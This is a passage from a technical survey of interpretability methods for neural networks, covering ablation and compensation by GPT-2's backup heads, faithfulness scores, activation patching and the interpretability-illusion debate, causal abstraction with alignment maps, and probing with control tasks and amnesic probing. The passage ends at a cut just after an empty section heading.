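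Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. On their scale, +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between them. In the yes-or-no example, mean ablation is a dose of 0, but zero ablation is −10 when the answer is "yes" and +10 when it is "no". Ablation doesn't control the dose in real models either. For one of GPT-2's name movers, they found that mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of sentence pairs.

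Ahmad and colleagues studied four models as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. When the researchers changed that signal and measured 81 later parts, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. In the same experiment on the indirect-object task, the intervention could reach ten later heads. Seven responded in proportion, all opposing the signal. The researchers list five of these seven as backups, but the strongest by far is a negative name mover.

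This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for those heads. It is weaker evidence for an exact straight line, and the paper's own checks found that a slightly curved line predicted the intermediate doses better. It also doesn't establish Ahmad and colleagues' claim that compensation has a single explanation. Rushing and Nanda found compensation for a head followed only by the final normalisation, so a counterweight in a later part can't explain that case.

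Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, but this is compatible with the claim that they were active all along. If a head's own contribution happens to cancel its opposition to the main signal, the head adds nothing to the intact model's answer, and ablating it changes nothing. The head is dormant in that sense, but it is already responding to the signal.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, on nearly all tokens, even in undamaged models. This correction was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, and it is larger when the previous layer contributes more. Removing a layer from such a model also removes the reason for the next layer's correction, so part of the loss disappears even though nothing has been repaired.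 GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this correction cannot explain its backup heads.

"Compensation" is the safer word because it describes the result without implying a cause. The word also applies to injured brains and mutated genomes, but those can change over days or generations, while a language model compensates within a single calculation, without any change to its weights. It doesn't always compensate, however. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data and found that one of them often recovered from losing a later layer but typically not from losing an early one.

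### The same circuit with different scores

The choice of ablation also affects a circuit's faithfulness score, because the test ablates everything outside the circuit. Suppose the whole model has a margin of 4. The proposed circuit supplies 2, and a part the researchers missed supplies the other 2 whenever a name appears twice. If the averages come from sentences in which a name always appears twice, mean ablation preserves the missed part's contribution, and the circuit scores 100%. If they come from sentences with three different names, that contribution disappears, and the same circuit scores 50%. Wang and colleagues used three different names for this reason.

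Other choices can also affect the score. The indirect-object circuit consists of particular heads acting at particular words, so a researcher who leaves those heads working at every word is testing a larger circuit. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues reported that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method. They concluded that the scores reflect those choices as well as the circuit. Readers can therefore learn little from a figure such as 87% without knowing what replaced the rest of the model, and they can compare scores from two studies only if both used the same replacement.

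Optimal ablation, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in the same year, tries to remove one source of this arbitrariness. It replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least, rather than with zero or the mean. If the model doesn't need the information the component carries, some constant should work as well as the real output. Suppose a component outputs 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 20 on the tenth. Its mean is 2, which it never outputs, so later layers might handle that value badly. The best constant could be 0, and any remaining harm would be better evidence that the model needed to tell the two kinds of input apart.

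Optimal ablation doesn't stop the rest of the network from compensating, so an important component can still look unimportant. It also doesn't control the dose. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, any fixed value, including the least harmful constant, is a different dose for different pairs of prompts.

Researchers have not settled on a standard for evaluating claims about mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a common framework but still lists evaluation among the open problems. The recent work on GPT-2 has clarified what a faithfulness score leaves out, but it hasn't produced a score that is independent of the method.

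### What ablation can establish

Defenders of ablation can accept most of these criticisms. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablating an important component still tends to have some effect. Rushing and Nanda add that researchers looking for a circuit need to know only which components matter, not exactly how much. A few components usually matter far more than the rest. Suppose one has a direct effect of 1 and another of 0.01, and the network compensates for 70% of the first and none of the second. Ablating them then has effects of 0.3 and 0.01, so the first is still 30 times larger.

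This argument works best when the differences are large and the compensation is similar everywhere. It fails for components near the borderline, and it can also fail for central ones such as the name movers, the three heads that write the answer. Ranking groups of heads by the effect of removing them would have put this group surprisingly low. Researchers therefore need a further test before ruling out a component whose removal has no detectable effect.

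A large effect is more informative if it appears under different ablation methods. If zero, mean and resample ablation all ruin a behaviour, and other disturbances of the same size do not, the model was very probably using something the component supplied. Observing the component alone could not show this.

Researchers can also separate the damage from the model's response to it by holding the backups at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did. Often, researchers next copy an activation from one run of the model into another instead of deleting it, which lets them choose what information changes.

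## Patching activations and the problem of rival explanations

Activation patching means replacing an activation from one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with two sentences for a language model to complete, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence, the source, and stores the output of one component, such as an attention head. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, the target, but replaces that head's output with the stored one, which the later layers then use. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the head probably carries information about which city the landmark is in. Repeating this for every component shows where in the model that information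 affects the answer.

Most patches move the answer only part of the way, so researchers usually report a fraction. Suppose the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome is 4 in the source run and −2 in the target run, and the patch raises the target run's difference to 1. The patch has covered 3 of the 6 points between the two runs, or 50%.

The result depends on the choice of sentences. A component that signals that the next word should be a city does the same thing for both landmarks, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Patching it might have an effect if the source were "The Eiffel Tower is made of", which doesn't call for a city. Patching finds the components that carry the difference between two inputs. Its main advantage is that everything the inputs share stays the same. As with ablation, later components can respond to the change and hide part of its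 effect.

### Patching along a direction

A component's activation is usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which may carry several kinds of information at once. Many researchers assume that each kind corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers. In the earlier example of two neurons that hold p + q and p − q, the direction for p weights both neurons equally.

To patch one direction, the experimenter changes the target's activation along it by just enough to match the source, and changes nothing at right angles to it. If v is the list of weights, scaled to have length 1, then

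patched = target + (v · source − v · target) v

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose p is 3 and q is 1 in the target, so the neurons hold (4, 2), and p is 5 and q is 0 in the source, so they hold (5, 5). Patching along the direction for p adds 2 to each neuron and gives (6, 4). Now p is 5 and q is still 1, as intended. Copying the first neuron alone would have given (5, 2), which makes p 3.5 and q 1.5.

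Makelov and colleagues constructed a small network in which the same procedure is misleading. The network takes one number, x, computes three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The activation h₁ does not affect the output. Changing h₂ would, but h₂ is 0 for every input, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

| Copied from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 | Activations | Output |
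|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) stands for the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 5 in the source and 1 in the target. The patch raises the sum by 4 without changing the difference between h₁ and h₂, so it adds 2 to each. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had copied h₃. Yet in normal use neither of the patched activations carries x to the output. The patch works because h₁ differs between the runs, and moving along (1, 1, 0) turns that difference into a change in h₂, which the output does respond to.

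Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They call h₁ disconnected, because changing it never affects the output, and h₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. One warning sign, shown in the table, is that copying a single direction within h₁ and h₂ changes the output, although copying both in full does not. Another is that no input could produce the activations (3, 2, 1), since every input sets h₂ to 0.

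### The same pattern in GPT-2

To find out whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John. In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to pick the other name.

The block in layer 8 that processes each token separately lies between the two groups. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes almost nothing to the task. It computes 3,072 activations and reduces them to 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. At least three quarters of the activation dimensions (2,304 of 3,072) are therefore disconnected, like h₁.

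Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which starts with an arbitrary direction and trains it until patching along it changes the model's answers as intended. They searched for a direction that carried the position of the names, once in the block and once in the residual stream just after layer 8, and tested each direction on sentences with new names and wording. In the table, "margin removed" is the share of the correct name's lead that the patch eliminates. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

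| What the patch copies | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The block behaves much like the small network. Patching one direction removes almost half of the margin, but patching the whole block slightly increases it, and most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there with an even stronger effect. Finding a direction that works in this block is therefore poor evidence that training put any information about names into it.

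The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks, though "disconnected" here means disconnected from the name movers, because every direction in the residual stream is read by some later part of the model. Makelov and colleagues also found independent support for this direction. Without using the model's answers, they calculated which direction would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its similarity to the trained direction was 0.78, on a scale where unrelated directions would score about 0.03 and identical ones 1. So patching along a direction can locate something the model uses, but the patch's effect on the answer isn't enough to show that it has.

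### Is it an illusion?

Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions are probably common but regard them as discoveries about how networks represent information.

Their best argument is a rearrangement of the small network's arithmetic. Since 2h₂ equals (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), the output is also

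(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃,

which for an ordinary input is x − x + x. On this description, h₁ + h₂ does carry a copy of x, but a second copy cancels it. The patch changes one copy and not the other, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Nothing in linear algebra makes h₁ and h₂ the true coordinates and their sum and difference artificial ones.

Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network, but reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as the block and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every block between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel perfectly.

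Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because it would reject h₃, which both teams regard as a good explanation. In their calculation, the test reduces the output from 5 to 1.8. But removing the disconnected part also shortens the direction's weight vector from length 1 to about 0.45, and they did not scale it back up. They say in a footnote that doing so would make the drop in output larger, but in this network it restores the output to 5.

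The test doesn't help here, because the misleading direction passes it too. The small network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves either nothing or the one direction that affects the output. Patching along that direction always gives 5. GPT-2's block produces 768 numbers, so different directions leave different remainders, and the test can be informative.

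The other disagreement is about the size of the effect in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that flips only 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large share of a tiny margin is still tiny. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch reduces this to 0.5025, the patch has removed half the margin with no meaningful effect. But GPT-2's average margin on this task is about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that margin cuts the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal, and three effects of this size would reliably change the answer. Still, a strict threshold offers some protection, since requiring a patch to flip most answers would have ruled out the direction in the block.

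Makelov and colleagues found stronger effects when they patched single facts, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction found this way may only mean "give the source's answer". This criticism is fair for the experiment on facts but doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new sentences for the test.

The two teams agree about where GPT-2 represents the position of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers, while patches in the block flipped about 4%. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) later published a version of the original paper with Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply. The remaining dispute is over whether a direction that can control an answer counts as part of how the model normally produces it. Whichever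 side is right, patching the whole block indicates that the block as a whole does not supply the position of the names.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Distributed alignment search belongs to a broader approach called causal abstraction, in which researchers test the claim that a network implements a simpler algorithm. They make matching interventions on both and check whether the results agree.

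*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives four items, arranged in two pairs, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

Suppose the target is A A B C. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The source is D E F F, where only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "no". The researcher replaces the algorithm's result for the first pair in the target with its result for the first pair in the source. The algorithm now has "no match" for both pairs, so it outputs "yes". The researcher then makes the same change in the network, copying the activations thought to hold that result from its run on the source into its run on the target. If the network also outputs "yes", it has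 passed one test. This is called an interchange intervention, and the share of such tests that the network passes is its interchange intervention accuracy.

The example is a demanding test because both original answers are "no", so a patch that merely carried over the source's answer would fail. Activation patching on its own shows that changing an activation affects the output, whereas an interchange intervention tests a specific prediction about what that effect will be.

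### Several circuits and several algorithms

More than one algorithm may pass every test. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out all the others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues found that explanations of the small networks they studied were not identifiable. Researchers can look for a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and look for it in the network. Sun and Toneva report in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) that neither approach gives a unique result, because one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits. Green describes a similar many-to-many relation in biology.

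A network small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. It receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

- h₁ is 1 if at least one input is 1
- h₂ is 1 if both inputs are 1
- h₃ is 1 if only a is 1
- h₄ is 1 if only b is 1

The network answers 1 if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0. There are 16 ways to keep some of the units and set the rest to zero, and six of them are perfectly faithful, meaning that they still give the right answer for all four inputs. Two of the six are also minimal, meaning that removing any other unit would make at least one answer wrong. One keeps h₁ and h₂, and its algorithm is "at least one, but not both", while the other keeps h₃ and h₄, and its algorithm is "only a, or only b".

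A test for completeness would show that neither circuit fully explains the network's behavior. Deleting h₁ and h₂ removes the entire first circuit, yet the network still works. The network runs both algorithms, so this ambiguity comes from redundancy, and a more thorough experimenter could resolve it.

Ambiguity can also arise without any redundancy. Suppose another network for the same task has only two hidden units. One holds a + b, the other holds 1 if both inputs are 1, and the network answers 1 if the first unit minus twice the second is greater than 0. The first unit could stand for "at least one input is 1" or for "the number of inputs that are 1". Both readings correctly predict the network's answer after every possible swap of activations between runs. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to look at the number the network compares with 0. Swapping a 2 into the first unit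 in a run where it normally holds 1 changes that number from 1 to 2, which fits the second reading better.

### A mapping that can match anything

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which specifies where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction allows maps of any complexity, but most researchers have used linear ones, which can only place variables along directions in the network's activation space. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect one exists between essentially any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task.

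The proof requires five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input. In every layer, each possible answer must be reachable from some activation. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. The network must also solve the task. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable, but they acknowledge that the ones about lost information and reachable answers can fail in some settings.

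The result is easier to understand if we picture the map as an enormous lookup table. Because every input produces a distinct activation, the map identifies the input from its activation and looks up the values that the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, it looks up the answer the algorithm would now give and outputs an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map computes what the algorithm would, so the network has to supply only a record of the input and a way of producing answers.

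The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train maps. They used reversible neural networks because the map has to convert altered variables back into activations. In a small network trained to compare pairs, linear maps worked well in early layers but much less well in the third, while more powerful maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher using only linear maps would have concluded that the results of the comparisons were easier to find in the early layers, a difference that disappears with the more powerful maps.

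Untrained networks gave the most worrying results. With random weights, the small network reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a task with only two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on completing sentences with the right name. The algorithm they tried to match to the models chooses the answer based on the order in which the names appear. Powerful maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size tested, with 100% accuracy. Such maps also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, even though those models never learned the task. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover networks that can't solve the task.

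Testing on new inputs catches some of these spurious matches. When the test used different names from the map's training, accuracy was low, so the map had presumably learned something about particular names. This is a good reason to require new names, as Makelov and colleagues did. But testing on new inputs isn't a complete safeguard, because the 80% for the untrained network that compared pairs also came from examples held out of the map's training.

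A match is more informative if the map has to be linear, because a linear map can compute much less on its own. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and a variable is "yes" when they have the same sign. "Yes" can be (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and "no" can be (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No linear map can separate the two, because both average (0, 0). A nonlinear map could multiply the activations and get 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". So if a linear map succeeds, some earlier part of the network must already have compared the signs.

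Accepting only linear maps means assuming that networks store information linearly. In the example, the two activations might be raw inputs that the network has not yet compared, in which case the linear map correctly finds nothing. But the network might already have made the comparison and stored the result in a form that a linear map can't recover. The assumption rules out this second possibility without testing it. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do store some information non-linearly. They see no principled way to decide how powerful a map should be, and they note that researchers had the same argument about probes without settling it.

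Sutter and colleagues' results with the largest Pythia model they tested, at 410 million parameters, give some support to linear maps. During training, the linear map became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the most powerful map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear assumption but that they can't formally justify the inclination. Linear maps can also mislead. They sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, and the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's block was also linear.

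### Stating the assumptions

Economists usually have to state their assumptions when they claim that one thing causes another. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. They list three assumptions behind a typical patching study: that the components studied include every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant one, and that the chosen measure reflects the behaviour of interest. In the small network with h = (x, 0, x), patching along (1, 1, 0) violates the second assumption, and a researcher who had written it down might have thought to patch h₁ and h₂ in full.

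Lin and Liu propose that each paper say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. The main text should list the assumptions, test at least one or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

To show the need for this, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and three more did so to some extent. Two people then assessed 30 papers and found no dedicated sections. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the assessors' disagreements.

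The larger audit is much weaker evidence than it looks. The assessors saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and year, and an abstract would rarely mention a section on assumptions even if the paper had one. The assessors also agreed only modestly about how far the papers disclosed their assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu acknowledge both limits but still treat the absence of dedicated sections as a firm finding.

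The smaller audit can also be harsh. It records no test by Wang and colleagues that could have counted against their circuit, although the circuit partly failed their completeness test. The proposal is sensible and doesn't depend on the counts. Following it would have made it easier for readers to see which conclusions depended on Wang and colleagues having found every pathway, though it would not have identified the ones they missed.

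Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with a more tractable problem, which is that researchers often report a score without saying how uncertain it is. Asiaee treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated range of inputs and interventions. If a researcher fixes the number of tests in advance and each test gives a result between 0 and 1, then to estimate the average to within ε with probability 1 − δ it is enough to run

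n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 738 tests. For 2 points it is 4,612.

Many researchers instead watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes the usual margin of error too narrow. Asiaee gives margins that stay valid however often someone checks. In the simplest version, the margin after 1,000 tests is 9.5 points, compared with 4.3 for a researcher who committed to that number beforehand. A more refined version needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests to reach a conclusion. When Asiaee applied these margins to GPT-2's circuit for choosing names, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

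A claim that an explanation is accurate applies only to the stated range of interventions. If an explanation has ten variables and the experimenter swaps each with a probability of 0.1, a typical test changes one of them, while a probability of 0.5 typically changes five. The explanation could score well when few variables are swapped and badly when many are, and both scores could be correct.

Certification can't distinguish between explanations that pass the same tests. Patching along (1, 1, 0) in the small network gives the intended output for every pair of inputs, so Asiaee's method would certify it with a score that approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

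Sun and Toneva test whether two networks have the same explanation without choosing what that explanation is. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. Then they compare the variants' activations and compute a score. The score is near 0 if variants of the same network are always more alike than variants of different networks, and near 1 if either kind of pair is equally likely to be more alike.

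To check the method, they built 100 networks for each of six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that used the same algorithm got high scores. The four algorithms that sorted the numbers scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the two that counted. On the name-choosing task, the average scores within the Pythia and GPT-2 families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between the families was 0.13. Earlier studies had also found that the two families used different circuits.

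This could save a lot of work if it lets researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But it requires a circuit complete enough to show which components are safe to alter, and GPT-2's backup heads show how easily a component can look unimportant. The comparison also uses linear similarity, so it relies partly on the same assumption as a linear alignment map. Researchers studying the small model would still have to choose among the explanations that fit it.

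### Are rival explanations harmless?

Researchers may not need to choose between rival explanations. Wu and colleagues expect complex models to have several distinct and fully correct abstractions, and do not regard this as a defect. One might argue that if two explanations predict equally well, it makes no difference which one a researcher uses.

This is right for some rival explanations. In the small network with h = (x, 0, x), the formulas 2h₂ + h₃ and (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ give the same prediction of the output for every input and every possible change to the activations, because they are the same arithmetic. Similarly, someone who cares only about yes-or-no answers can read the unit that holds a + b either way.

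Such cases count against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network's idealised internal explanation is unique. Both formulas match the activations at each layer, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, because they describe the same activations in different coordinates. If explanations should also be simple, the shorter formula is better. But how simple an explanation looks depends on the coordinates used to write it, so the network alone doesn't determine which formula is better.

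Other rival explanations predict equally well only until someone tries a new test. Suppose a researcher drops the cancelling terms and says that x reaches the output through h₁ + h₂. This explanation fits every ordinary input and the patch along (1, 1, 0), but it implies that setting h₃ to zero will not change the output, which in fact falls to 0. In the network with four hidden units, someone who thought h₁ and h₂ were the whole mechanism might delete them to stop the network from solving the task, but the network would still solve it. The powerful maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained language models matched the algorithm perfectly for familiar names but failed with new ones.

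How much a rival explanation matters therefore depends on what the researcher wants to do. A researcher who wants to predict a model's answers to ordinary questions may not need to know which of two circuits produces them. But removing an ability, or changing how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, requires an explanation that has already held up under similar changes. Agreement on the original tests is weak evidence that an explanation will hold up under those changes.

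## Reading information out of a network with probes

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. Unlike ablation and patching, probing does not change what the network computes.

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know the property, and store the activations from one layer. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the probe's weights until it predicts the property well, then test it on new inputs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and predicts, for example, "noun" if the total passes a threshold. More powerful probes have a hidden layer of their own.

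High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, which would not show that the pond represents the word. The probe may also have computed much of the answer itself. If the activations preserve the whole sentence in some form, a powerful enough probe could learn grammar from its training examples and apply it to the sentence.

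### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The study trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, each distinct word was given a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

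| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest memorises so well that its 97.3% accuracy is only weak evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised many of the real labels, but doesn't prove that it did.

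Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and knowing the word is often enough to predict its part of speech. The small lead in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

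*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests had suggested it was selective. Activations carry information about which word is present, so success on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring, instead of accuracy, how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorised labels need a longer message than labels that follow a simple pattern.

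Researchers still use control tasks, and the best ones target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. Performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 main probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

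Barez and colleagues reasonably take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but a network can encode a property without using it.

### Information the network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of these networks only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks with the task because it never varied. Yet probes could still tell past from present in new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did about as well on networks trained on sentences in both tenses.

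Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word representations. When the networks learned their own, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again whether or not tense varied in training. In a simpler experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was noise. Networks with fewer units stored less about it and did the task equally well.

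A probe's accuracy alone therefore can't show what a network relies on. Similarly, the transistors that looked tuned to pixel brightness had no direct role in displaying it. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, though a probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

### Removing the information

If a network uses a property, removing it from the activations should harm the network's performance. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always giving the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the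 altered activations.

Probes of BERT identified the start of a phrase 85% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59% of the time. But removing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, how accurately a probe detected a property was almost unrelated to how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions.

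The input in that test included the word BERT had to predict, which made the task easy. When the experimenters hid the word, removing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 57.5%. BERT may therefore rely slightly on information about phrase starts. The experimenters altered only the last layer, so BERT may also have used that information in an earlier one.

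Removing other properties had very large effects that are harder to interpret. To remove grammatical relations, such as which noun is a verb's subject, the method deleted up to 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. Deleting that many would harm almost any ability that depended on the activations. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and compared the original method with two more precise ones. One of these, mean projection, deletes one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average activation and the average of the rest. The table shows BERT's word accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

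| Property | Repeated probes | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, the original method did less harm than deleting random directions, so it gives no evidence that BERT uses those properties. Mean projection always did more harm than its random control. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is therefore better than it was in 2020, although the effect is now a fall of about 15 points instead of 85.

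### What else goes missing

Random directions are an incomplete control because a probe's mistakes are systematic. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may rely partly on other information even if the property's own features would give perfect accuracy.

Suppose a network stores two numbers for each pair of sentences. One, n, is positive if the second sentence contains a negation. The other, c, is positive if the sentences contradict each other, and the network decides by looking only at c. There are four equally common kinds of pair:

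| n and c | After removing "negation" |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3, −1 | 2, −2 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| −3, 1 | −2, 2 |

A probe could identify negation perfectly from n alone, but many probes are trained to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. Using n alone, the nearest examples lie 1 unit from the boundary. Giving n and c equal weight puts every example about 1.4 units away, so the probe learns those weights. Deleting the probe's direction then sets c to zero for half of the pairs. The network does no better than chance on those pairs, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The experimenter wrongly concludes that the network was using negation.

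Another check that Elazar and colleagues used would also mislead in this example. They gave BERT back the correct label for the removed property, retrained its output layer, and took a recovery as evidence that losing that property could account for the damage. If the label is 1 for negation and −1 otherwise, the example network can subtract the first remaining number from the label to get c exactly, so it recovers fully.

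Mean projection works perfectly here because the average value of c is the same with and without negation. It would also go wrong if pairs such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) were more common than the others, because the average of c would then differ between the two cases. Removing a property more precisely reduces the problem but does not eliminate it when two properties usually occur together.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the danger with classifiers they had trained not to use the property. On a set of real sentence pairs, removing negation with repeated probes eventually reduced a classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated. On artificial data, stopping the removal sooner could leave a classifier more dependent on the property than it was at the start.

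### Replacing instead of removing

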